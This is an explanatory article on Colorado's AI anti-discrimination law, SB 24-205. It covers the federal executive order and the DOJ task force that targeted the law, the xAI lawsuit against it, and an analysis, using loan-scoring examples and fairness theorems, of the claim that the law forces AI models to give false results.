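# The Colorado AI Act as a target of the US Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force

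## What the Colorado AI Act required, and why its own governor doubted it

The Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) was the first broad US state law against discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that singled out the act and created the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department group that challenges state AI laws in court. The department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the act in April 2026. The law never took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), Colorado repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, and the replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state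 AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal that still named the old law.

### What the law covered

Most of the act's duties applied to "high-risk" systems. The act's text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined these as AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or the price or terms of, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

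The act defined "substantial factor" more broadly than the phrase suggests, covering any AI output that assisted in a decision and could alter the outcome. A credit score that a loan officer consults would therefore qualify even if the officer makes the final decision. The act exempted systems meant for a narrow procedural task. It also exempted a long list of ordinary software, from spreadsheets to spam filters, unless the software became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. One duty applied to AI more widely, requiring companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system unless a reasonable person would find that obvious.

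The act divided companies into developers, which build an AI system or deliberately change it in a way that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, and deployers, which use a high-risk system. Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". A developer's duty covered only the system's intended and contracted uses.

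### The definition of algorithmic discrimination

The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as "any condition in which the use of an artificial intelligence system results in ..." because of an actual or perceived protected characteristic. These characteristics were race, color, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, age, disability, veteran status, genetic information, reproductive health, limited proficiency in English, and any other classification that state or federal law protects.

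"Treatment" and "impact" correspond to two ideas in US civil rights law. Disparate treatment is deliberate discrimination, such as an employer turning someone down because of race. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they measured anyone's ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

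A disparity alone does not decide such a case. In employment law, the plaintiff must first show that a specific practice causes the disparity. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparity. If the same steps applied to credit, a lender whose model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another would argue that the model's inputs predict default, and the dispute would then be over whether a model with less disparity could predict it as well.

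The word "unlawful" matters in the Colorado definition of algorithmic discrimination, but the act did not define it. The most natural reading is that it refers to what other laws prohibit, so a disparity that a company could justify by business necessity would not be algorithmic discrimination. One problem with this reading is that the act listed more protected characteristics than many older statutes did. For limited proficiency in English, for example, a lender might have struggled to say which other law made a given disparity unlawful.

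The definition also had exclusions. A company could test its own system for bias without committing algorithmic discrimination. It could also use a high-risk system for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer might use an AI tool to find and invite candidates from groups that rarely apply. The exclusion mentioned expanding the pool but not choosing from it, so it did not evidently protect an employer that preferred some applicants over others once they had applied.

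### One loan application, step by step

Suppose an online lender with 200 employees buys a credit-scoring model from a software company and uses it on applicants in Colorado. Under the act, the software company is the developer and the lender is the deployer. A bank or credit union would be treated differently, because the act deemed it compliant if its regulator examined its use of such systems under rules at least as strict as the act's.

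The software company had to give the lender documentation of the model's foreseeable uses, known harmful uses, limitations and known risks of discrimination. The documentation also had to cover the type of data used to train the model, the tests the company had run before the sale, and how a person should monitor the model in use. As far as feasible, the company also had to provide whatever the lender needed for its own assessment. It had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. It could withhold trade secrets.

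The lender then needed a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment describing the model's purpose, its input data and outputs, the metrics for judging its performance, any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps the lender had taken to address that risk. The lender had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after it last used the model. It also had to check every year that the model was not causing discrimination.

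A lender with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program, the assessment and a public statement about its systems if it did not train the model on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed and shared any comparable assessment the developer had done. It still had to meet all the obligations to applicants described below.

Before the decision, the lender had to notify the applicant that a high-risk system would be used in making it, describe the system in plain language and provide its own contact details. If the lender refused the loan, it had to give the principal reasons, including how and how much the model had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data, such as a debt belonging to someone else, and could appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review where technically feasible.

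If the lender later discovered that the model had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the state attorney general. The software company had 90 days to notify the attorney general and every known customer after its own testing or a credible report from a lender revealed the problem. The attorney general could also ask either company for its paperwork. The act did not set an approval rate or specify whom the lender had to accept. Any pressure it put on the model's outputs came from the duty of care and the requirement to document what the company had done about the risks it found.

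Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. The act did not specify a fine, but it made a violation a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, from which The Colorado Sun (2025) and other outlets derived a maximum of $20,000 per violation. A company that had carried out its documentation and assessment duties was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Neither protection would have applied in a suit under an older civil rights statute.

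### Polis's signing statement

Polis, a Democrat who had started internet businesses in the 1990s, signed the bill "with reservations" and explained them in a letter to the legislature. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the law, wrote in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* that the letter could have passed for a veto notice.

Polis's most fundamental objection was that the law disregarded intent. According to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), he wrote that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, but that this one departed from that practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He urged legislators to reexamine the idea before the law took effect, and questioned whether AI should have its own anti-discrimination framework.

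The letter gave an incomplete account of existing law. Employers had faced liability for unintended disparate impact for more than fifty years, and the word "unlawful" tied the Colorado definition to law of that kind. The bigger change was the duty to look for risks in advance and document them, across eight areas of life. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs a Denver AI company, came closer to identifying this change when he asked, in a Colorado Newsline report that Route Fifty republished, whether the state was moving from actual discrimination to "the risk of discrimination before it happens". R Street endorsed Polis's complaint about regulating results, which is hard to reconcile with its argument in the same article that AI oversight should focus on outputs and outcomes.

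Polis also objected to the burden of compliance. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quoted his letter's description of a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" doing business in the state. "All" was an overstatement, since the heavy duties applied only to high-risk systems, but companies with such systems faced a long list of them. There is little evidence of what compliance would have cost. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cited an estimate of around $20,000 per company in the first year for a similar California measure aimed at larger businesses. That sum would matter little to a large lender but might strain a startup, particularly if several states each passed their own version.

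Polis's third complaint was that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and competition. He asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" that would preempt, or override, the varying state requirements. He also wanted the legislature and industry to work for nearly two years to "fine tune the provisions". *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, in The Sum & Substance, reported that he wanted a further bill to bring the law into line with evidence-based recommendations if the federal government did not act. He signed the act because he found the guardrails and the long lead time adequate, and because he hoped to start a national conversation.

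### The sponsors' case

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the Denver Democrat who wrote the bill, had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on matching bills that other states could copy. Connecticut's governor then threatened a veto, and the Polis administration pressed Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, though he had not planned for Colorado to go first on its own. He told the Senate that the bill had started out much broader and that its core was now "high-risk discrimination", according to The Sum & Substance, a Colorado news site on business and politics. The bill passed the Senate 28-7 and the House 41-22.

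Supporters outside the legislature thought the act was, if anything, too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that enforcement was feeble and the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets were too broad. He still called it "as good as I could hope for", given that, by his account, it descended from model legislation by a company that sells HR software. The Colorado Technology Association feared the act was too strong. It argued that rejected applicants would not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them, so they could appeal any decision simply because it was adverse. The association was correct about the right of appeal, which did not depend on any sign of discrimination.

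Other industry fears had less support in the act's text. Cerkovnik worried that a maker of general-purpose language models would be liable if a bank fed loan applications into one. But a developer's duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, and the act exempted chat systems with a suitable use policy unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The model maker would have had a good defense, though it might have needed legal advice to identify it.

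### The failed revision of 2025

Within a month of the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in an open letter to revise the law. In the 2025 legislative session, Rodriguez's bill, SB 25-318, would have narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, exempted some small companies, dropped some of the reporting duties and delayed the law's start to 2027.

Weiser thought Senate Bill 25-318 did not go far enough. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) argued that AI can no longer be cleanly separated from ordinary software, so imposing duties on everyone who adopts it would burden organizations that were not ready. He proposed that deployers at first only disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions, while developers handle impact assessments, and he asked for a year's delay. He also warned that duties on deployers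 would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. This warning carries more weight than the usual complaint about regulation because only his department could enforce the act. The bill died, a last attempt at a delay also failed, and legislators adjourned in May without changing the law, as KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reported.

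On 5 August Weiser told a conference in Denver that the law was "really problematic" and needed fixing. He added that nobody had brought him in before it passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). These remarks fit poorly with the record from 2024. His office testified at the time that the bill had too few guardrails, and the day before the signing Axios ran the headline *Colorado attorney general backs AI bill that governor may veto* (2024).

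Polis and Weiser agreed that the law was flawed but disagreed about a federal remedy. In May 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Polis's office told the Reason Foundation that he supported "pre-empting state law for several years to give Congress time" to write a national standard. Weiser co-led a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general against the ban (*Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs*, 2025). He accepted that federal law might one day displace Colorado's, but he objected to removing state law without a replacement.

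### The special session and the new date

Polis called legislators back on 21 August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap of roughly $750 million, and also put the AI law on the agenda. He worried about the law's cost to state and local government and to business, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Rodriguez thought a special session was the wrong place to address the subject.

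*Colorado's AI Act*, a commentary by Simon that strongly favors the law, describes four competing bills. One would have repealed the act and replaced it with technology-neutral language against discrimination. Another would have limited it to employment and public safety. A third, House Bill 1008, would have kept little beyond basic disclosure. Rodriguez's own Senate Bill 4 was a full rewrite that reduced paperwork but still required companies to explain adverse decisions. More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence it.

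By the night of Sunday 24 August, the Democratic leaders believed they had a deal. Rodriguez had already dropped a requirement that deployers list the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced a decision. The deal failed over liability. Senate Bill 4 would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so either could have to pay for all of a harm that both had caused, and Rodriguez removed the safe harbors that had limited the provision. Technology companies objected that no other state had such a rule and that AI development would leave Colorado. By Monday morning the deal no longer had enough votes, and withdrawing the amendment did not win them back.

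Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer advocates, unions, educators and some businesses had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce said the change would have raised legal risks for all businesses. School boards and school executives could not afford to comply with the existing law by February, The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported. The 2024 act relied on paperwork in advance and barred private suits under it. The rewrite would have reduced the paperwork but increased companies' liability when something went wrong, and the technology industry rejected it.

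Rodriguez then cut Senate Bill 4 down to a single change, delaying the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The bill kept its official title, which still included the words "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems". Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored both the 2024 law and the rewrite, took her name off the bill in protest and urged colleagues to vote no. The delay passed the House 48-14 and the Senate 29-3, and nearly all the opposition came from Democrats who wanted the law to start on time. Polis signed it on 28 August. Simon took the outcome as proof that the law "refuses to be moved", since every duty had survived, but the law lasted less than nine more months.

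Before the year ended, a draft of Trump's executive order became public that included a threat to withhold federal funds from Colorado over the law. Weiser repeated in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that the law had "much room for improvement". He called the threat unlawful and unconstitutional, and promised to go to court if Trump signed the order.

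## The claim that the law forces AI models to give false results

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, opens with three complaints about state regulation of AI. It says that fifty separate regimes make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups, that state laws increasingly require companies "to embed ideological bias within models", and that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders. It gives an example only for the complaint about ideological bias. According to the order, a new Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results", because companies would try to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

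The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* pointed out that the order singles out no other state's law. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper for Colorado legislators, also drew attention to the passage. The definition in the Colorado act covered "unlawful differential treatment or impact", but the order's quotation from it begins after the word "unlawful".

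### The task force and the missing list

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Attorney General created it on 9 January 2026 in a one-page memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and its members come from the department's senior offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division.

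The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively. In 2023 the Supreme Court made challenges on this ground harder to win when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers outside California. The Colorado AI Act concerned decisions about Colorado residents. Preemption requires a valid federal rule that conflicts with the state law, and Congress had passed no general law on AI discrimination.

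None of these grounds makes a state law invalid simply because it produces false results. A law that made lenders' models less accurate would be bad policy, but a court could strike it down only if it also violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law. The order suggests two legal bases for challenging such a law. One is the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to compel speech. The other is the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission to interpret.

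Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called the plan a hodgepodge of "faulty legal theories" in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (2026). Some supporters of a national standard also doubt that lawsuits can deliver one. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that litigation can address only one law at a time and that each plaintiff has to prove the law unconstitutional.

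The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws, which was supposed to supply the task force's targets. At a minimum, the evaluation had to identify laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might compel unconstitutional disclosures. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, presumed that Colorado's act would be on the list. On 19 February, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked the department to include it, along with a New York law on AI safety, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

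The department did not publish the list by the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had neither completed nor announced it, and Jung wrote on 22 June that it was still unpublished. There has been no sign of it since. Colorado repealed the act in May, before the department had formally classed it as onerous.

The delay also held up federal broadband money. Under the order, states with onerous AI laws would lose their share of a broadband program's "non-deployment" funds, which are left over for purposes other than building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that in March the agency in charge postponed its guidance on how states could spend this $21 billion and which states might be ineligible. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026)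 reported that six senators were still pressing for guidance at the end of September.

The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit on 24 April without waiting for the list. The extent of the task force's involvement is unclear. Jung credits it with the case, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the White House had given no indication of enforcing the order in court, but it did not discuss the Colorado case.

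### The argument in four premises

The order does not explain how a law against discrimination would lead to false results. The argument appears to need four premises:

1. An accurate model can produce unequal results between groups.
2. The Colorado AI Act made companies liable for such results.
3. The only way to avoid liability is to change the model's output.
4. A changed output is false.

The order says only that the law "may" force false results, so its claim could be defended if companies often faced this pressure, even if the premises did not hold for every model.

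### A loan example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and a model gives each person a score equal to their true chance of repaying. In group A, 60 people score 0.8 and 40 score 0.3. In group B, 40 score 0.8 and 60 score 0.3. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and can expect 80% of the borrowers in each group to repay.

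A lender worried about the gap could overwrite 20 of group B's low scores with 0.8. The approval rates would then be equal, but the 20 new scores would be false, which is the outcome the order warns about. The model would predict 48 repayments from group B's 60 borrowers, when the lender should expect only 38 (32 from the original 40 borrowers and 6 from the 20 it added). If the lender used the scores to set interest rates, it would charge those 20 people too little for the risk.

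The lender could instead leave the scores alone and approve the same 20 people. Every prediction would remain true, and only the decision would change. The loans would be just as risky, but the lender would know this in advance. Expected repayment among group B's approved borrowers would still fall from 80% to about 63%. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, which would make 0.5 a sensible cutoff, the lender's expected profit from group B would fall by a third.

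In a different version of this example, the model is wrong about 20 of group B's low scorers, who actually repay 80% of the time. Perhaps they have always paid their rent on time, but the model considers only loans and credit cards. Raising their scores to 0.8 would equalize the approval rates and make the model more accurate.

Finally, the lender could keep its rule and defend it as a business necessity by arguing that the scores predict repayment. Neither the scores nor the decisions would change.

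| Response | Group B approved | Group B's scores | Expected repayment among group B's borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite 20 low scores | 60% | 20 become false | 63% (the scores predict 80%) |
| Approve 20 low scorers, leave scores alone | 60% | All true | 63% |
| Correct 20 scores that were too low | 60% | More accurate than before | 80% |
| Keep the rule and justify it | 40% | All true | 80% |

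Overwriting scores would also create a legal problem for the lender, which would still reject all 40 group A applicants with a score of 0.3. If the groups differ by race or sex, favoring 20 people from group B on that basis is deliberate differential treatment, which federal credit law generally prohibits. The Colorado definition covered unlawful treatment as well as unlawful impact, so the act also discouraged this. Approving the 20 people without changing their scores would create the same problem.

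### Accurate models and unequal results

The premise that an accurate model can produce unequal results is correct. In the loan example, 60 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay on average, so even a lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve more of group A.

Two theorems make a related point about measures of fairness. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in their 2016 paper *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three properties that a fair score might have:

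- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who score 0.8, 80% repay, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance among repayers:** people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance among defaulters:** people who default have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can have all three properties only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, which here is the share of people who repay.

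The core of the proof starts from the assumption that repayers average a score of x and defaulters a score of y in both groups. If p is a group's base rate, its average score is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration makes that average equal to p. When the groups have different values of p, this can hold for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the loan example, the scores are calibrated but imperfect and the base rates are 60% and 50%, so the average for repayers, defaulters or both must differ between the groups. Repayers average 0.70 in group A and 0.62 in group B, and defaulters average 0.45 and 0.38.

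Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions in the 2017 paper *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Let v be the share of approved applicants who repay, m the share of eventual repayers whom the lender would refuse, and f the share of eventual defaulters whom it would approve. These quantities always satisfy

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups repay at different rates, but approved applicants repay at the same rate in both, an imperfect predictor cannot refuse the same share of repayers in each group and also approve the same share of defaulters. In the example, 80% of approved applicants in each group repay. The lender refuses 20% of group A's repayers but 36% of group B's, and approves 30% of group A's defaulters but 16% of group B's.

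These theorems partly support the order's claim. When base rates differ between groups, an accurate but imperfect model will fail some reasonable test of fairness, and the Colorado AI Act did not specify which test mattered. If a regulator required equal average scores across groups, both among people who repay and among those who default, a company could comply only by giving up calibration, which would make some of its scores false.

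But the theorems do not show that any law requires equality on these measures, and neither concerns approval rates, where a disparate impact case usually starts. A lender can also adjust error rates by moving its cutoffs, without changing the scores. Both theorems also take the recorded outcome as given, although it may be a poor measure of what matters.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a case of this in their 2019 paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US health systems used the algorithm to select patients for extra care. It scored patients by how much they were predicted to cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the scores were misleading about health, because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white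 patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Liability and the word "unlawful"

The premise that the act made companies liable for unequal results depends on how the omitted word, "unlawful," is read. If it limited the definition to disparities that other laws prohibit, a lender that could prove business necessity would not have been liable. Even if a disparity was unlawful, a company that had used reasonable care would not have been liable under the act's duty of care.

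The order's reading is still plausible. The act did not define the word, and Polis himself had read the law as regulating results. A company's lawyers could not have been sure that a court would accept the narrower reading, and Colorado repealed the act before any court could decide.

### Ways to avoid liability

A lender had other ways to avoid liability besides changing the model's output. It could have justified its rule, as in the example, collected better data about every applicant, or looked for a different model. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas explained in *Model Multiplicity*, a 2022 paper, that many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, so one of them may have a smaller gap between groups. Switching to that model would change some people's scores without making the predictions less accurate overall.

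The order's claim is stronger if "force" means strong pressure. Defending a model in court is expensive, so a cautious company might have preferred to eliminate the gap during training by programming the model to treat differences between groups as errors. Such training can make results more equal but less accurate, and it is harder to detect than overwriting scores one by one. No one knows how many companies would have done this, because the act never took effect.

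Federal disparate impact law has for decades put much the same pressure on employers that use aptitude tests and lenders that use statistical models. If that pressure is a good reason to reject Colorado's act, it is also a reason to reject disparate impact law in general. Trump appears to accept this, since in April 2025 he ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. People who think those rules are justified will therefore find this argument against Colorado's act much less persuasive, whatever they think about AI.

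### Scores, decisions and chatbot answers

Whether a changed output is false depends on the kind of output. A credit score is a prediction, and a lender can check it by following many people with the same score and counting how many repay. The lender sees repayment only from people it approved, however, so it may never learn that it scored some rejected applicants too low. There is still a fact about how likely those applicants were to repay, and their scores can be wrong about it.

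A decision to approve a loan is neither true nor false. Approving 20 risky borrowers might be unprofitable, unfair and illegal, but it does not misstate anything if the lender keeps the original scores. The order's phrase "false results" does not distinguish between scores and decisions.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump that supports the order, objects to "Colorado-style ideological mandates" and wants Americans to have AI "without politically biased outputs". This concern applies more to chatbots and image generators than to credit models. In February 2024, for example, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it had depicted German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. The pictures were historically false, partly because Google had tried to make the model show a diverse range of people.

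The Colorado AI Act would hardly have affected such a case, since an image generator does not help decide who gets a loan or a job. Truth is also a less useful standard for many questions on which people suspect chatbots of bias. A chatbot asked whether affirmative action is fair can get the history or the law wrong, but the question itself has no agreed answer.

Some systems within the act's scope are harder to classify. A tool that ranks job applicants both predicts who would do well and recommends whom to interview first. If the vendor moves some candidates up to reduce a disparity, the new order misleads an employer who takes it as a pure forecast of performance. The vendor may be able to avoid this by explaining in its documentation how it made the ranking.

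## The federal lawsuit and Colorado's replacement of the law

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the Colorado AI Act was due to start. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a database entry that reproduces the court's docket, counts six constitutional claims. As Jenner & Block summarized them, xAI argued that the act compelled speech and discriminated against some viewpoints, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague in key provisions, and denied equal protection of the laws. xAI also alleged that the act would make developers give up the pursuit of objective truth to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. That allegation is close to the executive order's claim about false results.

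### The Justice Department's equal protection argument

On 24 April the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The department took up only the equal protection claim.

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, not private companies. If a state sorts people by race, it must show that it has a compelling reason and that no milder means would work. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied this test to end race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Courts are less strict about sex and much less strict about age and disability, so the Justice Department's argument is strongest for race. Because the Colorado AI Act did not itself sort anyone by race, the department had to show that the act forced or encouraged companies to do so.

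The federal lawsuit challenged the act for two reasons, according to the Justice Department's (2026) press release. The act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and it exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

In a passage reproduced by the Clearinghouse, the complaint argues about disparate impact that deployers had to monitor a system's real-world outputs, assess the risk of unlawful differential treatment and take corrective action, even if no court had found anything unlawful. It argues that because outputs will inevitably show disparities, deployers who fear liability will change their systems until the disparities are gone, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Calibration here means tuning results to the make-up of the population, not the statistical property of the same name.

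The department is right that a deployer had to pay attention to race, because a lender cannot find a racial gap in its approvals without knowing or estimating its applicants' race. But measuring a gap does not involve treating anyone differently. Pauline Kim, a scholar of employment law, argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that designers can take race into account in many ways, and that only some of them are discriminatory. Checking whether a model predicts repayment equally well for Black and white borrowers, for example, does not discriminate against anyone.

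The argument is weaker where it moves from unlawful treatment to disparities in general. Unlike the executive order, the complaint includes the word "unlawful" when describing what deployers had to assess. But it then assumes that deployers would have to eliminate any disparity, even one that a lender could have justified by business necessity.

Still, a cautious company might have equalized its results, and courts have sometimes held the government responsible for such pressure. In *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down hiring rules for broadcasters. The Federal Communications Commission had compared each station's staff with the local workforce and examined stations with few minority employees more closely. The court held that this pushed stations to hire by race, although the rules set no quota. The case is probably the department's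 best precedent, but it does not bind a court in Colorado, and the Colorado AI Act had no numerical benchmark like the commission's.

The Supreme Court has left open the larger question of whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outscored Black and Hispanic ones. The Court ruled against the city under employment law, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide the constitutional question. In 2015, the Court accepted disparate impact claims in housing, but warned that liability for a statistical gap alone could lead to quotas and raise serious constitutional questions.

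The constitutional scholar Richard Primus suggested in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010) that New Haven's mistake may have been to create visible victims, people who had taken the exam and then lost the benefit of it. The majority in *Ricci* also accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all races while designing a test. On this view, a software company that chose a less discriminatory model before selling it would be safe, but a lender that rescored existing applicants by race would not. A lender that monitored its results and adjusted its model for future applicants would fall in between. The department aimed its argument at this last case when it stressed corrective action "in ongoing use".

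The argument about the diversity exclusion is narrower. The Justice Department described the exclusion as a carve-out for "discriminatory algorithms", but it covered only systems used to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. An employer that preferred some applicants by race when choosing among them would still have violated federal employment law, regardless of Colorado's exemption. The department can reasonably reply that a state does more than stay silent when it exempts conduct because it approves of the motive, and that the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that states may not encourage private discrimination. But even if a court agreed, it could have struck down the exclusion and left the rest of the act in place.

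Colorado has not answered these claims in court. Its answer was due on 12 June, but a court order in April suspended that deadline.

### Equal protection and the executive order

The executive order listed interstate commerce, preemption, and any other way a state law might be unlawful as grounds for suing states. Equal protection fits only the last of these. Domenico's order admitting the United States to the case suggests why the department chose that ground. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that someone else has started if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance, which the Acting Attorney General did. Domenico therefore let the department in without judging the merits of its argument. The department left the commerce claim to xAI, which had already raised it.

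The filings listed on the docket name the government's lawyers, and the press release quotes the heads of the Civil Rights Division and the Civil Division, but none of these documents mentions the AI Litigation Task Force. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) called the intervention consistent with the executive order that set up the task force. That describes the policy fairly but does not establish who worked on the case. Some of the task force's members come from the Civil Division, so the division's lawyers could have worked on the case either as task force members or as part of their regular duties.

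The claim about false results appears in the press release, where Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, spoke of laws "that force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias". The objection in the passage of the complaint quoted above is instead that companies would take account of demographics. Equal protection does not depend on accuracy. A lender that raised scores based on race could violate federal law even if the new scores predicted repayment better, while a law that made every score less accurate without regard to race would not raise an equal protection issue.

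### The pause on enforcement

Weiser had promised to go to court if Trump signed the executive order, but his office was much less combative in the xAI case. It joined both plaintiffs in asking for a pause and declined to comment on the intervention, according to Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*.

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on 27 April. The order bars Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation over violations of the Colorado AI Act or of "any legislation replacing or amending" it from that legislative session. This covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while a case continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and can amend its complaint at the same time.

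The order restricts what Weiser may do about violations by anyone, not just xAI. Some reports described it as protecting only xAI, possibly because the company had asked for an injunction covering only itself.

The order also bars the attorney general from later pursuing violations that occur during the pause. If the court rules on 1 April 2027, for example, the attorney general could pursue violations from 16 April onward but not one from February. Nobody knows how long the pause will last, and the order has no provision for what happens if xAI never files its request. As of 16 November the docket showed no such request, and the latest entries concerned a lawyer's withdrawal from the case in October.

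### The working group and SB 26-189

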